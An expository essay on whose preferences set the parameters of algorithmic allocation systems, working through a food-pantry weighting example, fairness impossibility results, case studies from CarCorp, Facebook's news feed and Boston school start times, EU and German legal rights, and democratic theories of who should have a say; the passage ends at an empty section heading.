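# Whose preferences set the parameters of algorithmic systems, and how stakeholders' preferences have been elicited

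## What are an algorithm's parameters, and why do they need value judgements?

Many organisations use algorithms to decide who gets something scarce, such as a donated kidney, a school place or the top slot in a news feed. An algorithm's parameters are the numbers and rules in it that a person had to choose. Some are purely technical. Others set how much one patient's years of waiting count against another's medical urgency, and a different setting would send the kidney to someone else. Research on these choices draws on computer science, economics and moral philosophy. Some researchers argue about who ought to make the choices. Others run experiments in which they ask the people an algorithm affects what they want, and try to turn the answers into numbers the algorithm can use.

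### Two pantries and one carload of food

Suppose a food charity has one carload of surplus food and two pantries that want it. Pantry A is 2 miles from the donor, in an area with 10% poverty. Pantry B is 6 miles away, in an area with 40% poverty. The charity wants software to choose between them.

The facts about a case that an algorithm may use are its features. Here there are two, distance and poverty rate. Miles and percentages do not add up, so the charity puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearness is 1 minus miles divided by 10, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.4. Need is the poverty rate divided by 40%, which gives A 0.25 and B 1. The charity must then pick a weight, the number that fixes how much one feature counts against the others. Call the weight on nearness *w*, and let need have whatever remains:

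score = *w* × nearness + (1 − *w*) × need

This formula is the objective function: it scores the possible outcomes, and the algorithm looks for the outcome with the highest score. For the two pantries it gives

A: 0.8*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*) = 0.25 + 0.55*w*

B: 0.4*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.6*w*

A gets the food when its score, 0.25 + 0.55*w*, is higher than B's, 1 − 0.6*w*. This happens when 1.15*w* is larger than 0.75, which means *w* is above about 0.65. Below that, B gets the food. For example, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.70 when *w* is 0.5, so the food goes to B. When *w* is 0.8, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.52, so it goes to A.

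Better surveys and maps might correct the poverty rates and distances, but they would not help the charity decide whether *w* should be above or below 0.65. Its past decisions may help more. If its dispatchers have always sent such loads to A, they have acted as if *w* were above 0.65. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) sets out a statistical method for this kind of inference, which infers the value a policy implicitly placed on each recipient from who received a benefit and how much each stood to gain. The dispatchers' choices may reflect only time pressure, however. Even if they reflect what the dispatchers valued, the charity must still decide whether to keep choosing that way.

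Data can help a great deal in setting *w* if the charity doesn't care about nearness in itself and only wants as many hungry people as possible to eat. Analysts could estimate how much food spoils on long drives and how many volunteers quit over them, then compute the *w* that feeds the most people. Two recent works on organ transplants take a similar approach. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes asking people what the system should achieve and using optimisation to work out how. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, also want people to focus their judgement on ends, but they hold that organ allocation has no definite single objective. The pantry problem has none either, since the charity must still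 decide how many volunteer hours one more meal is worth. Somebody therefore still has to make a value judgement, though it may well be easier to make about the system's goals than about *w*.

### The less visible parameters

Constraints and thresholds can also decide the outcome, though weights get most of the attention. A constraint is a rule that removes options whatever their score. If the charity forbids drives of more than 5 miles, B is ruled out at every value of *w*. A threshold is a cut-off at which treatment changes. If only areas with at least 20% poverty are eligible, A is ruled out instead.

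The same value can enter as a constraint or as part of the objective, and the results differ. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted option over another, so the best-scoring solution tends to sit at the limit. A charity that maximises nearness, subject to sending 30% of its loads to poor areas, will probably send 30% and stop. In the paper's own example of city transport, private operators might maximise profit subject to a required level of access for low-income neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, but they can leave poor neighbourhoods with very different bus services. The set of options is also a choice, and the pantry software will never split the carload because nobody included that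 option.

The choice of scale also affects the decision. If the poverty rate is divided by 60% instead of 40%, A's need becomes 0.17 and B's 0.67, and the tipping point drops from 0.65 to about 0.56. A charity that had settled on *w* = 0.6 would now send the food to A instead of B, even though neither the pantries nor anyone's opinion had changed. So people can't usefully say how important nearness is until they know what range the numbers cover. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) handles this with "swing weighting", in which people weigh the gap between the worst and the best option on each feature. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing among them. Small changes in the weights can also change the winner. In an invented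 example from the same guidance, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by five points each turns a lead of 85 to 78.5 for one option into a lead of 83 to 82.5 for its rival.

The charity would still be making a value judgement if it weighted every feature equally. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual from the OECD and the European Commission for people who build country rankings, says that equal weights are still weights and that, whatever the method, "weights are essentially value judgements". Equal weighting can also be lopsided. If the charity adds median income as a third feature and gives each feature a third of the weight, need gets two thirds and distance gets one third. Statistical techniques can produce weights from the correlations among features, but how closely poverty correlates with distance has no bearing on how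 much either should count. The handbook concludes that the lack of an objective method does not discredit a composite score, provided its makers state their aims and show their working.

### Three normative choices

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) sorts the choices that need a value judgement into three kinds. It calls these choices normative, meaning that they concern what ought to be done.

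Someone has to define the value. In the example, "need" meant the poverty rate of the surrounding area, which is convenient but wrong for a pantry whose clients come from elsewhere. Fairness is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a person was treated less well than others from the complaint that she was not treated as she should be. An algorithm that treats everyone equally badly avoids only the first complaint. Even a modest principle such as treating similar people similarly can't be applied until someone decides who counts as similar.

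Someone also has to decide how to trade values off against each other, and *w* sets that trade-off. Lee and colleagues hold that there is no "right" balance between efficiency and fairness that optimisation could find.

Both decisions also have to fit their context. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research on dividing up tasks, in which some groups wanted random assignment that treated everyone alike, others wanted everyone's preferences satisfied to a similar degree, and others wanted working time to count as well. In Boston, the community pushed back against software designed to set school start times in a way that reduced racial disparities, and the city never adopted it. Lee and colleagues blame the designers for overlooking other values and constraints that mattered to the people affected. The case shows that a defensible definition of fairness is not enough to get a system accepted,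 though one failed project can't establish that a better-informed design would have survived.

### Why definitions of fairness collide

The charity can't adopt every reasonable definition of fairness at once, because some of them can conflict. Say it has ten carloads to give out this month, and pantry A serves 50 people while pantry B serves 200. Fairness between pantries requires giving each five loads, but fairness between clients requires giving two to A and eight to B. No allocation does both, because the pantries differ in size.

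The famous conflict concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that any given score went with the same rate of reoffending whether the defendant was Black or white. These claims are compatible. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2026) contain a small case with two groups, call them red and blue, which comes to this for every 100 people in each:

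| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 48 | 40 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 12 | 10 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 4 | 5 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 36 | 45 |

In both groups, 80% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people reoffend, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's standard. It is unfair by ProPublica's standard because it flags 12 of the 48 red people who never reoffend (25%), but 10 of the 55 blue people who never reoffend (18%).

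Suppose a court tries to fix this by removing flags from 15 of the 60 flagged red people, chosen at random because nobody knows which of them are harmless. On average, this clears 3 people who would not reoffend and 12 who would. The red false-alarm rate falls to 9 in 48, about 19%, which is close to the blue rate. But now 16 of the 55 unflagged red people reoffend, or 29%, compared with 10% of unflagged blue people, so the absence of a flag no longer indicates the same risk in both groups.

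Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no scoring method, human or mechanical, gets round this, outside two special cases. Either the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who in fact reoffend), or prediction is perfect. The heart of the matter fits in a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal *p*. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* that of people who don't, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then

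*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

must hold for each group with its own *p*. Subtract one group's equation from the other's, divide by the difference in base rates, and what remains is *x* − *y* = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction.

Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite checklist still fails some further test. The proof constructs that further test mathematically, so it may not measure anything people care about. They also showed that approximate fairness is possible but reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the gap in base rates. The older theorems take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption, because base rates depend partly on an algorithm's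 design if people change their behaviour in response to it.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes responses that range from loosening the fairness criteria to ranking some above others. A practitioner could decide that fairness requires only calibration and accept whatever error rates result. That is a serious position, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise concludes that practitioners must choose their ethical trade-offs explicitly and in context.

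### Asking the people involved

One way to make such choices is to ask the stakeholders, meaning the people or groups who run a system, use it or are affected by it. For the food charity, these are its staff, the donors, the volunteer drivers, the pantries and the people who eat the food. A preference is what a stakeholder wants, and how strongly, when they cannot have everything at once. Preference elicitation means asking structured questions to infer these preferences.

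The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British officials, calls preferences "necessarily subjective". It separates them from evidence about how well each option performs, which should come from data or experts. A driver who reports that the trip to B takes 25 minutes is giving evidence, but if she adds that this is too long for one carload, she is expressing a preference. The distinction matters because her knowledge of the road gives her no special authority over *w*.

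Stakeholders will disagree, so someone also has to choose an aggregation method, which combines their preferences into one decision or one set of parameters. Suppose three drivers want *w* at 0.7 and two pantry directors want it at 0.2. Averaging these values gives 0.5, which sends the food to B. If the five vote on the destination instead, A wins three to two.

*Human-Centered Approaches to Fair and Responsible AI* (Lee, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2020) is a proposal for a one-day workshop at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and reports no experiment. It argues that stakeholders' goals may conflict with each other and with the AI system, so people must make informed trade-offs in an acceptable and fair way. It also argues that statistically fair results can still strike people as unfair if the process was unfair or ignored a community's norms. The proposal invites papers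 on nine topics, including "Methods for stakeholder participation in AI design".

This is a reasonable research agenda, but the pantry example shows only that someone must choose *w*, not who should. A reader could accept the example and still think that the charity's director should choose alone, since she answers for the results. The case for involving everyone else needs its own arguments and evidence. The agenda builds on a 2019 experiment by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in which a food charity's stakeholders set the weights themselves.

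## Who sets the parameters today?

The director of the imaginary food charity would know that she was choosing *w*. But in real organisations, a parameter's value is often a by-product of another decision, such as which data to buy or which new button to promote. The person making that decision may not think of it as a judgement about anyone's interests.

### A company: how "quality" became a credit score above 500

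Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such decision inside a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, given the pseudonym CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

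At first the staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and settled on defining a lead as good for a dealer if that dealer would finance it. The data scientists then had to match each borrower with the dealer most likely to finance them.

This required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute because dealers relied on them, but US law barred CarCorp from getting anyone's exact score without consent. It had score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, bought or borrowed from suppliers who divided the scale differently, so one supplier's 476–525 range overlapped with another's 451–500. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a borrower's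 chances, so the business analysts defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Using a single cut-off made most of the overlaps irrelevant. The data scientists then had to predict which of the other 90% of leads had scores above 500.

So the staff adopted the threshold of 500 largely because it made messy data easier to handle. It also changed which borrowers stood to gain. Under the matching plan, most borrowers would have gone to a dealer, because even for a weak applicant some dealer would be the most likely to lend. With the threshold, someone scoring 480 might never reach a dealer, including one who had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have repeated the dealers' past habits, including their prejudices, whereas the threshold might have sent them borrowers they usually overlooked. Which plan is better depends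 on whether one worries more about access to loans or about biased dealers. The staff did not debate this, and chose based on the data they had and the price of getting more.

The company halted the project before the threshold turned anyone away. The models did little better than a coin flip near the cut-off, free tax data didn't help, and the team could not tell whether commercial data was worth buying without buying it first. This is one project at one firm, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others there. It is evidence against the view that executives pick a goal and technicians carry it out. It also shows a difficulty in consulting borrowers, who took no part in the discussions that Passi and Barocas describe. A survey about how to weight income against job history would have come too late to change the definition of "quality", which was already a score above 500.

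### A platform: what an angry face was worth

Facebook's staff, by contrast, knew they were choosing weights. The news feed scores each post for each user and sorts the posts by score, like the pantry formula but with thousands more terms. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal company documents to reconstruct how staff set the weights on a few of those terms.

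In 2017 people were posting less, and Facebook wanted to reverse the decline. It had recently added five emoji reactions to the familiar "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Staff reasoned that picking an emoji took a little more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response, and they made each one worth five likes. The company also had a habit of giving new features high weights so that people would take them up. In public it described the emoji as counting "a little more than likes". The weights then moved as follows:

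| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

If likes and angry faces were the only signals, a post with 30 angry faces would have outscored a post with 100 likes by 150 to 100 in 2017 and by 120 to 100 in 2018. After the first cut of 2020, the angry post would have scored only 45, and from September it would have scored zero.

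Employees had warned early on that rewarding controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and "toxic" posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight of anger, and some proposed keeping the weights of love and sad high because those reactions were safer. Senior managers did not accept the premise that different emotions could have different values. A staff member later wrote that caution had won. But weighting all the emotions equally was not neutral, just as equal weights were not neutral for the pantries. Some employees also had a real argument against cutting the weight of anger, pointing out that it is a core human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

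Facebook finally cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Users' preferences therefore had some influence, but staff decided what to ask, when to act on the answers and what to do about them. Once the weight was zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active on the site as before.

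Merrill and Oremus's headline makes anger sound central to the formula, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that all five emoji had the same weight. The reaction counts partly support this objection. According to a 2020 document, there were 429 million angry reactions a week and 63 billion likes. Even at five likes each, the angry reactions were equivalent to about 2.1 billion likes, or 3% of what the likes contributed, so anger can't have driven the whole feed. It could still push up particular posts, because angry reactions clustered on them.

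The episode also shows that a click can be a poor record of what someone wants. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once told a user that the angry reaction was a way to signal dislike, when at the time using it made the system show more similar posts. A weight that looks sensible alone can also be useless when combined with others. Staff could "demote" a suspect post by halving its score, which worked for an average post with a few hundred points. In 2019 a data scientist noticed that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so halving them made no difference.

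### A public agency: Boston's school start times

Boston's school officials consulted families at length, but their plan to change school start times collapsed within three weeks of its approval. Schools started in three waves, at about 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three of them in a morning. A 1990 policy required schools to rotate through the slots every five years, but the district never enforced it. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Poorer high-school students were more likely to have the earliest starts.

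In autumn 2016 the district surveyed parents and staff. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that built the optimiser, describes the method. Respondents scored start times at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. The analysts rescaled each person's answers so that the favourite time counted as 1 and the least favourite as 0, then averaged them within each school, counting a parent twice as much as a member of staff. The district chose that ratio. If one parent gives a start time 1 and one teacher gives it 0.4, the school's score is 0.8 with the double weight and 0.7 without it. The rescaling can also give identical scores to a parent who mildly prefers 8:00 to 7:15 and a parent who would lose her job if school started at 7:15.

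The most popular times fell between 8:00 and 8:30, but the buses could not serve every school at once. Parents disagreed even within a single school. The MIT team calculated that each extra point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. The district also received fewer answers from schools with more disadvantaged pupils. It gave up on maximising the preference score and asked about broader goals instead, reaching about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach.

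This produced four objectives: start more high-school students after 8:00, let fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and save money on buses to spend in classrooms. The district wanted all of this done equitably. The optimiser combined the objectives in a weighted sum, with weights that reflected the policymakers' priorities. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and the district then chose one of them.

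The result was excellent by its own measures. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, that of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%, and up to $18 million would go back into classrooms. Law professor Ellen Goodman reports in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Before, white students had the highest share, at 39%.

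The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families then saw the times for their own schools. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 84% of schools would change their start times, 17 elementary schools by two hours or more. Some children would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finish in the early afternoon, and after-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month. About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting, nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and five city councillors asked for a rethink. One of them, Michelle Wu, said no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and promised to vote against the schools' budget.

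Many of the protesters came from wealthier parts of the city and may have been defending good start times, but the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan. They argued that parents in low-paid jobs have less control over their hours and less money for childcare. This is an objection to how the district had defined equity. Its analysis counted start times, so it treated two children who start at 7:15 as equal even if only one family could pay for afternoon childcare.

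On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the new school start times. As GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported, he wrote that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Lee and colleagues blame the designers, but the designers could easily have handled disruption. Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for moving a school away from its current time among the options they explored with the district, though it was not one of the four main objectives. The Boston Globe opinion piece *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) seems about right.

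Goodman says the 17 meetings failed to bring this up because they did not make clear how the shifts would change children's days, and gave families no chance to try out the model. A parent can want teenagers to sleep longer and still reject the timetable that achieves it. That is a problem for the proposal, made for heart transplants, that people state the goals and leave the rest to optimisation. Boston did roughly that, and people noticed that a goal was missing only when they saw the results. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that families who understood the aims would have agreed the new schedule was better overall. Goodman is less sure, because more stability would have meant less equity and the losers might have objected to any version. The district never asked families about the alternative, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

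### Buying a system means setting its parameters

Boston also shows how much a buyer decides before any software exists. If the buyer leaves something out of the specification, either the vendor decides it or nobody does. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020), a group that includes two of the district's staff, describe how the city got its system through a national competition for a better way to build bus routes. Goodman points out that the competition did not require a tool that would let a family question its result or see how a change for one neighbourhood would disadvantage the others. The winners therefore had no reason to build one.

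*Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025), a workshop proposal, notes that most public agencies can't build AI systems themselves, so they buy them from private firms. It suggests writing participation into the contract, for instance by obliging the vendor to hold public consultations or design sessions with residents. Amsterdam's procurement strategy requires vendors to show how they will involve citizens, though the city was still working out how to judge whether they had done so. By 2021, at least 20 US jurisdictions had passed laws that put police purchases of surveillance technology under public oversight, which slowed the purchases down. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that participation leads to more responsible systems. A clause that requires a workshop is easy to satisfy,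 and Boston would have met it 17 times. It would have been more useful to require that residents get a working version to test before the final vote.

### The right to be told

European law entitles some affected people to learn what a parameter is, others to choose between settings, and others to bargain over the setting.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Platforms must describe these parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have for changing them. The description must at least name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If this rule had applied to Facebook in 2017, and reactions had been among the most significant criteria, the company would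 have had to say so and explain why they mattered more than likes. The article would not have required it to disclose that a reaction counted five times as much as a like.

Couriers and drivers who find work through an app get somewhat more from the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 9 obliges a platform to tell the people who work through it, self-employed or not, which main parameters its automated decision systems use, their relative importance, and how the worker's own data or behaviour affects the outcome. A courier might learn that turning down offers reduces her future work more than delivering late does. She can then adapt to the weights, but she has no say in setting them.

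### The right to choose

Users of the largest platforms also have a limited choice. Article 38 of the DSA requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using a person's data to predict their interests. A chronological feed is the usual example. Where a platform offers several versions, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the part of the interface where content is ranked.

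Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed that wasn't based on profiling, but switched them back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, which owns both platforms, shortly before the Dutch elections of October 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts how the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that making people choose repeatedly wears them down and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices in place and make the option easy to find, or pay a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply.

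Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, after a court had suspended enforcement until the end of December. The elections were long over by then, and about 4% of users still had to wait until mid-March. By the time the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta no longer contested the breach in those proceedings, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the point elsewhere. The judges raised the cap on the penalties from €5 million to €10 million because the lower cap gave a company of Meta's means too little reason to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap in 50 days. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds.

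The case gives Dutch users a lasting choice between two feeds, but it does not let them set the weights behind either one. Meta still designs both, so a user who wants a personalised feed with less anger in it has to accept the one Meta offers. Fabbri also wonders whether people will use the control.

Regulators can influence the weights more directly, at least in principle. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its "For You" feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the concern was "rabbit holes", in which one video about sadness or body image leads to a long run of similar videos. If the finding stands, TikTok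 will have to change how the feed works, and officials in Brussels will judge, without users' participation, whether the change is enough.

### The right to bargain

The Platform Work Directive requires more than disclosure for workers who count as employees. Under Article 13, a platform must inform and consult their representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes how it uses one. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. But once the platform has properly consulted the representatives, it can go ahead over their objections.

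German employers often can't set the parameters alone. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, a works council, which employees elect to represent them within a firm, has a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts have read "designed to" broadly, to include any system capable of such monitoring. If the two sides fail to agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

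Section 95 comes even closer to bargaining over *w* itself. An employer needs the works council's approval for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and since 2021 the act has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with the help of artificial intelligence. German firms that cut jobs often rank employees with a scheme that gives points for years of service, age, dependants and severe disability. In 2005 the Federal Labour Court held that such a scheme needs the council's approval. The number of points for a child relative to a year of service is a weight in the same sense as in the pantry formula, and the employees it affects negotiate it through their elected representatives.

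These powers cover only a company's own workforce. A works council can't tell a company what to sell or which customers to serve, and a company has no council if its employees never elected one. CarCorp's borrowers would have had no seat on a council, nor would a self-employed courier. Boston's parents had no such right either, and had only a petition and a councillor's threat to vote down the budget.

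## Whose preferences should count?

Boston surveyed parents and staff, and German employers bargain with works councils. In both cases, someone had already decided whose preferences counted. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and separates it from measurement, the procedure for finding out what those people want, and aggregation, the method of combining their answers. Baum was writing about AI systems that would learn their ethics from society, but the same distinctions apply to any algorithm whose parameters depend on people's preferences.

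Baum argues that designers can't avoid making ethical choices by having systems learn from society, as some hope to, because society has no single view to learn. The result depends on whom designers include, how they ask and how they combine the answers. They also can't use the process to decide whose views count, because some people must already have a vote before anyone can vote on who else gets one. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

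Designers can also decide whose preferences count without realizing it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, so only their preferences counted, and they soon taught it obscenities. Baum also imagines a driverless car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. The occupants benefit by getting home sooner, but the pollution affects everyone else. According to one study he cites, energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on how the car is programmed.

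### A hospital that could operate in the evening

Philosophers have proposed several rules for who should have a say, and an invented hospital shows how they differ. Its software schedules operations and the nurses who staff them. One of its parameters is a constraint, the latest hour at which an operation may finish. The limit is now 5 p.m., and the hospital could move it to 8 p.m. This would affect four groups:

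| Group | Number | Effect of the 8 p.m. limit | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on the waiting list | 600 | Average wait falls from 10 weeks to 7 | 8 p.m. |
| Nurses | 60 | Two evening shifts a week | 5 p.m. |
| Managers | 6 | They meet their waiting-time target | 8 p.m. |
| Taxpayers | 300,000 | £3 more tax a year each | 5 p.m. |

To keep the sums simple, assume that nobody belongs to two groups and that everyone votes for what suits them.

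### Everyone affected

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and the options depend on who sets the agenda. If the hospital could pay for evening operations by closing its maternity ward, pregnant women have an interest in the decision, even if nobody ever puts that idea to a vote. On this reading, a national government would have to give a say to nearly everyone in the world.

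If all four groups vote at the hospital, 5 p.m. wins 300,060 to 606. Almost all the winning votes come from people with £3 at stake.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle can then no longer separate one electorate from another, which was its original purpose. Goodin's later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, proposes several tiers of government, so that local matters are decided locally and outsiders vote only on matters that concern them too. This is a reasonable answer for governments, but it doesn't help the hospital decide whether £3 a year is enough of a concern.

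*Defining the demos* makes the deeper objection that democracy is about people acting together, and that some people with interests, such as a patient in a coma, can't act. It would therefore limit what a group may decide instead of adding everyone affected to the group. The hospital could leave the choice to its managers but forbid any schedule that gives a nurse more than one evening shift a week. Such limits protect people who have no vote, but the number of evenings allowed is itself a parameter that someone has to set.

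### Everyone who has to obey

The all-subjected principle gives a vote to the people bound by a rule. Its rationale is that giving people orders needs more justification than merely affecting them. A new clinic across the road from a hospital might put the hospital's nurses out of work, but it would not be telling them what to do.

The schedule clearly binds the nurses, who would vote 60 to 0 to keep the 5 p.m. limit. It doesn't bind the taxpayers. The patients are a harder case, because the hospital can't force anyone to have an operation, but a patient who turns down her slot may go to the back of the queue. If that counts as being bound, the 600 patients outvote the 60 nurses and the limit becomes 8 p.m. Otherwise it stays at 5 p.m.

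The all-subjected principle doesn't keep the electorate small either. Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so those foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties with even the best account of being subject to a law. They suggest treating the people a law binds as a subset of the people it affects, and supplementing the all-subjected principle with the all-affected one. The hospital needs a supplement of this kind. If a doctor never refers a woman because the waiting list is too long, she has no order to obey, so the all-subjected principle gives her no say, even though she may be worse off than anyone on the list.

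### More say for those with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to what each person has at stake. A person's stake is the difference a decision makes to her interests, by which they mean how well her life goes, not just her finances. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give her a larger stake.

Equal votes are then right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal votes are disrespectful because they let people who hardly care about the outcome overrule people whose lives it changes. Personal freedoms follow from the same principle. For example, where a woman lives is mostly her own concern, so she should have most of the power to decide it.

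For the hospital, suppose a patient's shorter wait counts as 1, a nurse's year of evening shifts as 6, and a taxpayer's £3 as 0.001. The patients' votes then total 600, the nurses' 360 and the taxpayers' 300. Leaving aside the managers, who have little personally at stake, the nurses and taxpayers together win 5 p.m. by 660 to 600. If the £3 counts as 0.0005, the taxpayers' total falls to 150, and 8 p.m. wins by 600 to 510.

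Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, if everyone votes for their own interests, this kind of vote always picks the option with the larger sum of interests. Each person's vote weighs as much as she stands to gain or lose, so the side with more at stake in total wins. To give priority to people who are badly off, one can take the square root of each person's well-being score before comparing the options. A patient who moves from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale then has a stake of 0.32, while someone who moves from 8 to 9 has a stake of 0.17.

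Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even when stakes can be measured this well, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she would choose. The hospital may know that evening work makes a big difference to nurses without knowing that some would welcome it, because their partners are home by then to look after the children.

It is harder to decide who measures the stakes. Goodin warns that people who are asked how much they have at stake will exaggerate to gain influence. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, mentions reports that people in Los Angeles gave false answers to improve their scores for homelessness services. Audits can discourage this when the answers can be checked, but nobody can audit how much a nurse minds missing her children's bedtime. Brighouse and Fleurbaey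 accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, and they offer their principle as a guideline, not a formula. At the hospital, the person who chooses whether £3 counts as 0.001 or 0.0005 determines the outcome.

Goodin would rather give everyone one vote, provided the same body decides many different matters. Someone with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another, and over time these differences roughly even out. He admits that equal votes may not work for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board or a water board. A decision about a hospital's finishing time is narrower still, so equal votes are hard to defend there.

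Turnout can sometimes weight preferences by how much people have at stake, since those with little at stake often don't vote. If one taxpayer in a thousand answers the hospital's consultation, and everyone in the other groups does, 8 p.m. wins by 606 to 360. But turnout also depends on who has the time. Boston received fewer answers from schools with more disadvantaged pupils, though those families surely had at least as much at stake.

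### Those who know most

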